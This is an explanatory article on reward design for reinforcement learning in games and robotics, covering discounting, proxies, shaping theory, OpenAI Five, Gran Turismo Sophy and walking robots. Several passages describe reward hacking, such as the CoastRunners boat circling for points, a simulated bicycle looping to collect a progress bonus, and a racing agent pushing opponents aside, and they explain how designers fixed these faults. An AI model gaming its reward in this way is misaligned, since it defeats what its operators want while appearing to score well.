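# Reward design for reinforcement learning in games, robotics, warehouses, data centres and dialogue

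## What a reward function does, and what operators ask of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being given correct answers. The system acts, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards whatever made the numbers higher. The reward function is the rule that determines these numbers. Engineers have applied the method to board games, video games, walking robots, fleets of warehouse machines, data centre cooling and chatbots. In every case, somebody first had to express a goal as a calculation. The reward should reflect the aims of the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system.

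### A robot on a grid

A delivery robot might work on an office floor laid out in squares, one of which is the goal. The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are to move one square north, south, east or west. Its policy, the part that training changes, is the rule that picks an action in each state ("by the lift, go east"). One run from the starting square to the goal is an episode. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple reward function for this kind of task, with +10 for a move that ends on the goal and −1 for a move that ends anywhere else.

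At each step, the robot registers its state, the policy picks an action, the robot moves to a new square, and the reward function returns a number. After some number of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to high total rewards more likely, and the process repeats.

The total that matters is the return, the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

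$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first move, $r_2$ for the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks. Suppose the robot reaches the goal in three moves and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The rewards are −1, −1 and +10, and the return is −1 − 0.9 + (0.81 × 10) = 6.2. A five-move route earns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + (0.6561 × 10), or about 3.12. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the shorter route.

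The discount factor changes what the robot has an incentive to learn. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a robot that wanders forever collects a return of −10, while the five-move route returns 3.12. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the returns are −2 and −1.25, so arriving is only slightly better than never arriving. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces discounting to early reinforcement learning and to optimal control, the engineering theory of steering a system at least cost. Discounting is mathematically convenient, but nobody derived it from a study of what operators want.

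### Four things that go by the name of "the objective"

Suppose the three-move route passes through a doorway where staff queue for coffee, and the five-move route goes round them. The operator would happily accept the slower delivery, but the reward function gives 6.2 to the route through the queue and 3.12 to the detour, because it has no term for people. An outcome that the designer leaves out doesn't affect the score, however much people care about it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes this fault in a list of checks for reward functions.

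The example contains four separate things: what the operator wants, which is prompt delivery in an office where people can still get their coffee; the rewards used in training, +10 and −1; the measure the operator later uses to judge the robot, perhaps deliveries per day and the number of complaints; and the interests of the people in the queue, who neither run the robot nor send parcels with it.

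In the textbook set-up, a policy is evaluated on the same reward it was trained on. Knox and colleagues define a performance metric as a function that scores each policy, and in reinforcement learning that score is the expected return, the average return over many runs. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out that many researchers train on the discounted return but report the undiscounted one. They also argue that an average is often the wrong measure for a real system, because the operator may care about the worst-served user or the object that is hardest for the robot arm to grip. When the reward adds up several goals, such as speed and energy use, they recommend reporting each component separately so that readers can see the trade-offs behind the total.

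Sometimes the measure cannot serve as a reward because of its mathematical form. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh profit against risk. The ratio describes a whole trading record and is not a sum of values for single trades, so a designer who wants a good ratio needs some other number as the reward for each step.

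Operators should also keep the training reward separate from the final evaluation because, if they use the same number for both, they can't detect a fault in it from a high score. The office robot, for example, would pass with a score of 6.2 despite its faulty reward.

Knox and colleagues list who has a stake in how an autonomous car drives: passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, and society more broadly. How much weight each should get will differ between manufacturers and between regions with different driving cultures. They found no research on how to measure how well a reward function respects these interests.

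### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a measurable reward that stands in for what the operator wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the usual account. A true reward function $r^*$ expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, but it is too complex to write out exactly, so the system optimises an approximation, $\hat{r}$. This is an idealisation, since an operator may have no complete ranking of outcomes to approximate, but it gives a clear way to describe the gap between the proxy and what the operator wants.

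Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the aim behind it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a cleaning robot to show that a simple omission from the reward can make this possible. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the omission is harmless because no plan scores strictly higher than another on the reward while being strictly worse for the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning both other rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms.

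This simple reward can safely omit rooms only if, together, they do not outweigh any single room it counts. Ignoring differences in how much the rooms are worth can fail in the same way. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the reward pays 1 for each, the attic and bedroom together earn more reward than the kitchen alone (2 against 1), even though they are worth less (2.5 against 3).

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions "hackable" if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. They prove that when policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if one of the functions is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. Nearly every reward that anyone would use is therefore hackable in this sense, whether or not training would ever find the bad policy.

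*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms closer to an operator's worry that optimisation will make the system worse. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and the true reward ends up lower than under the base policy.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns, for example, that a reward for short hospital stays can reward premature discharge. Under ordinary care, a short stay may well be a sign of quick recovery, but a policy rewarded for short stays can also get them by sending people home ill. Over-optimisation is the problem that arises as training pushes harder on such a proxy.

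### Sparse and dense rewards

Designers also choose how often the reward gives the agent feedback. A sparse reward arrives rarely, for instance only when the task is complete, while a dense reward arrives at almost every step. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard versions for a task with a definite goal. The sparse reward is 1 if the current state achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is the negative of the distance between the current state and the goal, so it increases with each step closer.

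The sparse version is easy to write and hard to get wrong, but a robot that begins by moving at random may almost never reach the goal, and until it does, every attempt scores the same. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics* notes that learning from sparse rewards can be unacceptably slow on long tasks. A reward based on distance guides the robot from the first move, but it relies on the designer's guess about what counts as progress. On the office floor, a robot with a wall between it and the goal would score best in the short run by standing against the wall.

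The grid reward of +10 and −1 falls between the two, because how often a reward arrives is separate from how much information it carries. The learner receives a number at every move, but the −1 is the same in every direction and so doesn't indicate where the goal is.

### Why the aim resists being written down

Several obstacles make it hard for an operator to write the true aim into the reward, and better programming removes only some of them.

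Operators care about many things that no instrument measures. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention the wear on a robot's motors and joints, the build-up of deposits in pipes and vents, and the state of mind of a person using a recommender system. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat this as normal. In their procedure, the designer asks why each stated objective matters until only fundamental ones remain, and then finds measurable stand-ins. For a car trip, duration in seconds is a close stand-in for "minimise time". Peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) is a poorer stand-in for "minimise collisions", because the hard braking that prevents a crash also produces a spike in acceleration. Where an objective has no adequate stand-in, Shi and Knox suggest that the designer might redefine the objective. That may be the only practical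 course, but the aim can then shrink, unnoticed, to the part that can be measured.

Other results arrive too late. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that in online advertising and drug therapy the relevant rewards may be months away. Even in a car journey, much of the value depends on whether the passenger arrives, which is known only at the end. Knox and colleagues observe that this makes credit assignment difficult, because the learning algorithm has to work out which of thousands of small decisions caused the result. A designer who cannot wait uses an earlier signal as a proxy.

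Operators also have requirements that they do not state. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that operators and product managers often take safety limits for granted and so do not specify them. Logs of past operation are little help, because a well-run plant rarely breaks its limits and the logs therefore contain few examples of what to avoid. Keeping robots out of the coffee queue is another unstated requirement, which people think to mention only after a robot has driven through the queue.

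An operator who has named such a limit still has to decide how to express it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues against expressing strict clinical exclusions only as large penalties, since a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any penalty. The alternative is a constraint, a limit the system must respect that is kept separate from the quantity it maximises.

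Finally, the people whose wishes count may disagree. Any reward with several parts needs weights, and choosing them means judging whose losses matter and how much, which sensor data cannot settle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies a conflict between the claim that rewards are generally useful and the practice of reducing many individual desires to a single function.

### The five fields

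The obstacles fall differently on different kinds of work.

| Field | What the policy controls | Typical reward | What the operator wants beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | The moves of a player or character | A win or loss at the end, or the game's own score | Play that respects the spirit of the game, and a match other players enjoy |
| Robotics | Commands to motors and joints | A weighted sum, such as forward progress plus staying upright minus effort | Speed, low energy use, little wear, safety for people nearby |
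| Warehouses | Which machine takes which job, and by what route | Items or orders completed, less a charge for delay | A building that flows as a whole, and workable conditions for staff |
| Data centres | Settings of the cooling equipment | Energy used, with a minus sign | Temperatures within limits, and equipment that lasts |
| Dialogue | The text of a reply | A score from a reward model, which learns to predict people's judgements | Answers that are true and useful to people with differing wishes |

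The robotics reward follows the simulated walker that Yu and colleagues describe, a standard research task that rewards survival and forward movement and penalises effort. The operator's other wishes in that row come largely from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which reports that people running robots want fast operation, energy efficiency and reduced wear as well as success at the task.

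Reward design is easiest to start in games, because the rules already determine who won. In a data centre, the main quantity is also easy to read from a meter, and the difficulty is in handling the limits around it. In dialogue, there is no meter and the reward is the output of a trained model, so the designer has to worry about that model's errors as well as about what to measure.

### Simulation, field trial and live deployment

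Reports of success in these fields mix three grades of evidence. In a simulation, the policy acts inside a software model, and nothing outside the computer depends on the result. In a field trial, it controls real equipment or serves real users for a limited period, typically at a few sites with staff ready to take over. In a live deployment, it makes decisions in the operator's day-to-day business, with no planned end.

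Simulations differ greatly from real systems. In simulation, according to a 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, data are practically unlimited, mistakes do no harm, and the simulated world often behaves cleanly and predictably. A real system is slow, noisy and expensive to run, and the policy has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. Good simulators are also scarce, and the paper gives cooling plants as an example of a system too complex to model properly. Their 2020 follow-up measured part of the gap by adding difficulties such as delays and noise to simulated control tasks. Two algorithms that were then among the best failed quickly when several difficulties were combined, even in mild form.

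Games are the exception, because there the software is the real task. A chess program that wins on a computer has won at chess.

Simulation can reveal loopholes in a reward, since the policy can try millions of odd behaviours without harming anyone. But it has a weakness when used to judge a reward rather than an algorithm, because a simulator contains only what its builders put in. If they left out joint wear and the people in the corridor, a policy that ruins joints and blocks corridors will look excellent on every available measure. Field trials include the missing factors, but a trial of a few weeks may end before slow damage shows.

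Live results are the strongest evidence of what happens in practice, but they can mislead about the cause. A cooling policy that takes over in October will probably show lower energy use by December even if it has learned nothing, because the weather is colder. Operators therefore run A/B tests, live comparisons in which they assign users or time periods to one of two versions of a system. At the cooling plant, they could choose at random each morning whether the old controller or the new policy runs that day.

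## Games: a given score, and the points designers add to it

Even in games, where the rules supply a winner or a running score, the designer of a learning system must choose which number to use as the reward, and the choice visibly affects how the system plays.

### Winning, and winning by more

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, and the player with more points at the end wins. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from wins and losses, regardless of the margin. When well ahead, such a program would choose a move that wins 99% of the time, usually by one point, over a move that wins 97% of the time, usually by twenty. Go players call moves like this slack because they give away points that a person would have kept.

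Slack moves are fine if the operator only wants to win matches, but they are a nuisance to a student who uses the program to review a game. Once the result is settled, nearly every move has the same chance of winning, so the program can't show which one was worth more. Handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones, are similarly difficult because the program starts so far behind that all its moves look about equally bad.

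KataGo, a later open-source program, deals with this by counting points as well. It chooses moves using the value of winning plus a smaller, capped bonus for the expected margin. Without the cap, the program might risk losing a won game to try to win by more.

KataGo also uses the score in training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) calls the outcome of a game "noisy and binary" but points out that it follows directly from finer quantities. The program's neural network therefore learns to predict the final score difference and the owner of each point on the board. These extra predictions made learning noticeably more efficient. They are not rewards, because the network can get better at estimating the margin without giving the program any incentive to enlarge it.

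### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that researchers trained with this score as its reward. They had assumed that a system with a high score would also finish the race, and had included the game in an internal set of racing tests.

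The trained policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. The policy scored 20% more than human players on average, even though the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

The scoring rule worked as its makers intended. Human players already know what a race is, so the makers could leave the finish line out of the score and use the targets to make the course more interesting. High scores probably did correlate with good racing among human players, but that correlation broke down once training optimised for points alone.

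DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra points on the way to the real goal. OpenAI says the researchers added no points and used the game's score as it was. The two descriptions agree if we count the game's makers as the ones who did the shaping.

### Paying for progress

Designers add shaping rewards because a win or a finish can be too rare to learn from, but these rewards can become worth more than the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and ride it to a target. They gave it a bonus for progress towards the target, and the rider learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus indefinitely.

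For example, suppose the rider starts 100 metres from the goal and gets +1 for every metre towards it and 0 for every metre away. Riding straight there earns 100 and ends the episode. Riding 10 metres forward and 10 metres back earns 10 and returns the bicycle to where it started, so eleven of these trips earn 110, more than riding to the goal. Riding in circles also works, because part of every lap leads towards the goal. Adding a prize of 1,000 for arriving doesn't fix the problem if the ride has no time limit, because 111 trips earn 1,110, while riding straight to the goal earns 1,100.

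The obvious repair is to charge 1 for every metre away, so that the trip back cancels the trip out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For the bicycle, the potential could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

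$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, riding from 100 metres to 90 earns −90 − (−100) = +10, and riding back earns −100 − (−90) = −10. The loop earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

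because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. When $\gamma = 1$ and the path ends where it began, the sum is zero.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the shaping rewards around a single loop may not sum to zero. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and every 10 metres is one step, the move forward earns 0.9 × (−90) + 100 = 19 and the move back earns 0.9 × (−100) + 90 = 0, so the round trip gains reward again. But a rider who repeats it forever collects 19 + (0.81 × 19) + … = 100 from shaping, the same total as a rider who goes straight to the goal, so their returns differ only in the original reward for arriving.

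### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. They also showed that any other addition may make a worse policy optimal under the new reward, unless the designer can assume something further about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

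The guarantee depends on how episodes end, because the sum above still contains $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which varies with where and when the episode stops. Designers can remove this term by setting the potential to zero in every final state. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the 1999 result as applying to a single agent in a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The result does not cover several agents learning at once.

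The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the best possible policy, and a poor potential can still mislead the learner for a long time. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of future reward. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which experience can correct.

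Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward. If a designer had added it to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would have remained as rewarding as before.

Many practitioners use shaping without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most reinforcement learning successes in robotics have used simpler, direct shaping. The best-known system for a team video game did too.

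### OpenAI Five: a price list for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game by playing against current and earlier copies of itself. Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes, so a single reward at the end would give very little information about any one decision.

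The team therefore wrote a list of events that players generally consider good or bad, and put a number on each. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | The hero concerned |
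| Gaining one point of experience | +0.002 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

The designers subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy to avoid rewarding kills too much, since a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which the list already rewards. Overlapping terms like these make a long reward function hard to read, because no single line shows the total reward for an event.

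Destroying a barracks initially earns more than winning the match, but this reverses as the game goes on because the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes grow much stronger over a match, so without this correction the late game would produce far more reward than the early game, and training would concentrate on the end. After 45 minutes a barracks is worth about 0.6, while a win is still worth 5.

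The next adjustment subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If a hero earns 3 while the enemies average 2, the hero receives 1. Everything that helps one team now counts against the other, as it does in the match itself, so two teams that gather gold peacefully at the same rate receive no net reward for it.

The last adjustment is for credit within the team, which Berner and colleagues call "team spirit". If $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ has earned and $\bar\rho$ is the average over the five teammates, the hero receives

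$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With $\tau = 0$, the first hero keeps all 10. With $\tau = 0.3$, that hero receives 7.6 and the others 0.6 each. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 2.

The operator wants the team to win, which is a reason to set $\tau = 1$. But a beginner that receives a fifth of each teammate's reward has trouble telling which rewards came from its own actions. Training therefore started at $\tau = 0.3$, and the value was raised later, so that heroes could first learn to fight and then learn to cooperate. The same problem arises in fleets of warehouse machines, and difference rewards are another way to address it.

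Berner and colleagues modelled their list loosely on potential-based shaping but state that its guarantees do not apply. The gold reward shows why, since a hero keeps it even after spending or losing the gold. The same asymmetry caused the problem in the bicycle example. Subtracting the enemies' rewards and shrinking rewards later in the game should both limit how much reward a hero can get from endless gathering, although the team gives other reasons for these choices.

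In a small experiment, the team removed the list of intermediate points and rewarded only the final result. The system still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, reaching 155 on a skill scale where that program scores about 100 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. It needed much more practice than the version with the full list, and it seemed weaker early in matches. The intermediate points therefore mainly sped up learning, at least up to a score of 155. The comparison is slightly confounded because the win-only run also discounted later rewards far less.

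OpenAI Five's match record is limited evidence about its reward design. The system lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to nil, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting those that human players abandoned. But the team had fixed its list of rewards at the start of the project and made only minor changes afterwards. Between the defeats and the victories, it was mainly the amount of training, the network and the version of the game that changed.

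### Gran Turismo Sophy: speed, then manners

Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI, had the harder task of beating the best human drivers of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport without driving too aggressively. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Sophy's reward, a hand-tuned weighted sum of the kind usually used in robotics.

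The main term is progress. The system projects the car's position onto the centre line of the track ten times a second and rewards the metres gained since the last reading. A driver can gain metres by cutting corners, so the term switches off while the car is outside the track limits. The system also subtracts an off-course penalty, which is the time spent outside the limits multiplied by the square of the speed. The wall penalty is calculated the same way from the time in contact with a wall. Another penalty applies when the tyres slip sideways. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, squaring the speed made the off-course penalty very large, so the designers used speed instead of its square there and doubled the penalty at two difficult sets of bends.

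When the designers removed the off-course penalty as a test, the agent's lap times got worse, even though it was freer to cut corners. A penalty that discourages bad driving can evidently also help an agent learn to drive well.

With these terms, agents learned to drive very fast laps but not to race. An agent behind a quick opponent could follow it round the track and collect a large progress reward without ever risking an overtake. The designers added a passing bonus equal to the distance gained on each nearby opponent, with an equal loss when the opponent gained ground. Wurman and colleagues explain that the loss prevents "positive-cycle reward loops". Without it, an agent could earn the bonus repeatedly by dropping back and overtaking the same car. As with the bicycle, the solution is to reward gains in a quantity and penalise losses equally. The bonus doesn't exactly match the 1999 formula,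 because it applies only within a certain range of the other car and leaves out the discount factor.

None of the terms rewards finishing first. The discount factor, 0.9896 per tenth of a second, also gives distant rewards little weight. A reward ten seconds away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for about 0.2%. This may be part of the reason that, as the researchers observed, Sophy took the first chance to overtake on a straight, even when this left the opponent enough road to pass it again.

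Etiquette was the difficult part. When human stewards judge collisions in these races, they consider who was to blame and how the contact affected the cars, but the agent received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the attempts. The team first penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and the agent became timid, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. With a very large penalty, it avoided collisions by pulling over to the side of the road, waiting for everyone to pass, and then driving round alone.

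The designers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent had caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. With every version, the agent learned to hit other cars in ways the rules did not cover. Just over a week before its first public event, it was pushing opponents out of the way in a test race. The game's expert drivers told the team that stewards would disqualify it.

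The final reward combined the two approaches. It had a small penalty for any collision, which left no loophole, and a larger penalty for rear-ending another car that grew with the square of the difference in speed. For the Sarthe track, the designers added a penalty for contact that was probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The targeted penalties could be severe without making the agent avoid all traffic.

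The collision penalty had made earlier agents timid, but not this one. Sony AI credits two changes outside the reward. The agent had become better at driving close to other cars, and the team had chosen better opponents for its training. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while agents that trained against aggressive drivers learned that being near another car led to trouble, and kept away. A designer who saw only their behaviour might have wrongly blamed the penalties and adjusted those instead of the opponents.

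In July 2021, four Sophy cars lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70. In October they won the rematch by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the team enlarged the network, improved the training and the practice opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the reward changes. Separate tests give better evidence on the penalties. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty, the agents became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them far too unsporting.

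Training produced thousands of saved policies. To choose among them, a committee compared their lap times, collisions and performance in set-piece tests rather than relying on the reward, and then asked human drivers to race against the best candidates. Even so, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact in the October race at Sarthe.

### An opponent people want to play

Game studios need opponents that customers enjoy playing against, preferably of more than one kind, and rarely need one that beats champions. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) showed that rewards can produce this variety in *Blade & Soul*, an online game from the Korean company NCSOFT.

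Their agents fought one-on-one duels of up to three minutes. The basic reward was +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus any change in the agent's lead in health points, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained three agents with different additions:

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each tenth of a second | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health against opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
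| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a match, in seconds | 66.6 | 91.7 | 179.9 |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

Over a full three minutes, the aggressive agent's small time penalties add up to 14.4 before discounting, which is more than the reward for winning. The defensive agent had no incentive to finish early and almost always fought until time ran out.

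The aggressive agent had by far the best record, though each agent's record rests on only 10 or 12 games. In interviews after the first tests, the researchers learned that people often need a pause between exchanges and that this agent never allowed one. Denying players that pause helps the agent win but may make it tiring to play against. Oh and colleagues expected the method to be useful for designing levels and balancing the game, but they measured wins and match lengths, not whether players had fun.

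*Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) trained aggressive, balanced and counter-attacking agents, and found that all of them needed a penalty for every step. Without it, they stalled or got stuck repeating the same actions. *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), also on fighting games, builds its rewards from interchangeable terms, so a designer can make an opponent that, for example, defends more or favours special moves. Rewarding special moves raised their use by about 156% over the baseline.

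Terms like these let a designer control style, which is easier to measure than enjoyment. A beginner and a champion will enjoy different styles. Polyphony Digital, the studio behind Gran Turismo, faced this problem when it brought Sophy to ordinary players in Gran Turismo 7 in 2023. A car that laps faster than nearly every human is a good research result, but it would pull out of sight of most customers soon after the start.

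Winning is even less of a goal when the computer is the player's teammate. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes research on companion characters that cooperate with human players. A companion trained only to win might win by playing the whole game itself.

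## Robotics: adding up many hand-written terms

A robot has no built-in score, so an engineer who wants it to walk has to write the whole reward. This is usually a weighted sum of many small terms, as it was for Sony AI's racing agent. Choosing the weights is much of the work, because they determine how much speed the robot should give up for smoother steps or cooler motors.

### Nine terms for a walking robot

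Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published a reward that shows the usual construction. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a simulator that ran thousands of copies of it at once. Each copy received a commanded speed and heading, and its policy sent target positions to the joint motors 50 times a second. At every step, the reward function added up these terms:

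| Term | Quantity | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | φ(commanded minus actual horizontal speed) | +1 | Go as fast as commanded, in the right direction |
| Turn tracking | φ(commanded minus actual turning rate) | +0.5 | Turn as commanded |
| Vertical speed | Square of the body's up-and-down speed | −4 | No bouncing |
| Rocking | Square of the body's roll and pitch rates | −0.05 | A level body |
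| Joint motion | Squares of joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 | Smooth limbs |
| Torque | Square of the turning force at each joint | −0.00002 | Little effort |
| Action rate | Square of the change in the joint targets | −0.25 | No jerky commands |
| Collisions | Number of unwanted contacts | −0.001 | Knees and shins clear of obstacles |
| Foot air time | Seconds each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | +2 | Longer steps |

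The function φ(x) = exp(−x²/0.25) equals 1 when the robot matches the command exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Rudin and colleagues also multiply every weight by the length of a time step, which leaves the balance between the terms unchanged.

Only the two tracking terms describe the task, while the other seven describe how the robot should move. With the tracking terms alone, a policy could follow every command while hopping, shaking and making violent corrections, which would do no harm in a simulator but would wear out real motors. The collision term covers knees, shins, and feet that knock against a vertical surface such as the front of a stair. If the robot's body touches something, the episode ends and the robot loses any reward it could still have earned. The air-time term is there partly for looks, since Rudin and colleagues found longer steps more visually appealing.

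They did not report removing the terms one at a time, so the last column of the table gives the designers' reasons, not measured effects. Before they tuned the weights, the robot trotted but often dragged a leg or carried its body too high or too low. When they applied the method to Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk at all.

*Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions* tested reward terms in stages on a simulated glider learning to climb in a thermal, a column of rising air. With climb rate as the only reward, the glider never learned to fly stably and soon crashed. With an added penalty for instability, it flew steadily but did not find the thermal. It flew steadily and found the thermal only after the researchers also penalised distance from the thermal's centre. Climb rate alone expressed the aim,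 but the glider could not learn a stable flight policy from it.

A term's weight shows little about how much the term matters, because the quantities come in different units. Suppose each of a robot's twelve joints exerts 20 newton-metres of torque. The squares add up to 4,800, and the torque weight of 0.00002 turns this into a penalty of 0.096. At 40 newton-metres the penalty is 0.384, more than a third of what perfect speed tracking earns.

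### When standing still earns more

These penalties can make it worthwhile for a robot to do nothing. Suppose the command is to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second and the robot stands still. Its speed-tracking term is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(0.5-0)^2}{0.25}\right)=e^{-1}\approx 0.37$$

The robot earns a tracking reward of 1 for walking at exactly the right speed and 0.37 for standing still, a difference of 0.63. If walking adds more than 0.63 to the effort penalties, the robot earns more in total by standing. With a tracking weight other than 1, the threshold is 0.63 times that weight.

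The threshold depends heavily on the command:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Tracking reward for standing still | Extra penalty at which standing beats walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A set of weights can therefore produce a robot that walks briskly when told to and ignores slow commands.

The robot can also learn to walk too slowly. At half the commanded 0.5 metres per second, the tracking term is still 0.78. If the effort penalty is 0.7 at full speed and 0.35 at half speed, walking at full speed earns 0.30, standing earns 0.37, and walking at half speed earns 0.43. Training would favour half speed, and the operator might look for the fault in the motors rather than the reward.

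If the penalties are so large that every step loses reward, the robot's best plan is to fall over immediately, because that ends the episode and stops the losses. An alive bonus, a small reward for each step spent upright, guards against this.

Even well-chosen weights can hinder learning early in training. A robot that cannot yet walk is penalised for thrashing about and gets little tracking reward, while standing is comparatively easy to learn. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) start with small penalties and increase them as the robot stays up for longer. They report that this makes exploration considerably easier. This schedule does not change which behaviour earns the most reward under the final weights, so a designer still has to do the arithmetic above.

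Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, build the comparison with standing still into the reward. They reward a humanoid, a two-legged robot with a roughly human body, for matching a target acceleration:

$$r_{\text{acc}}=\frac{a(2g-a)}{a_{\max}^2}$$

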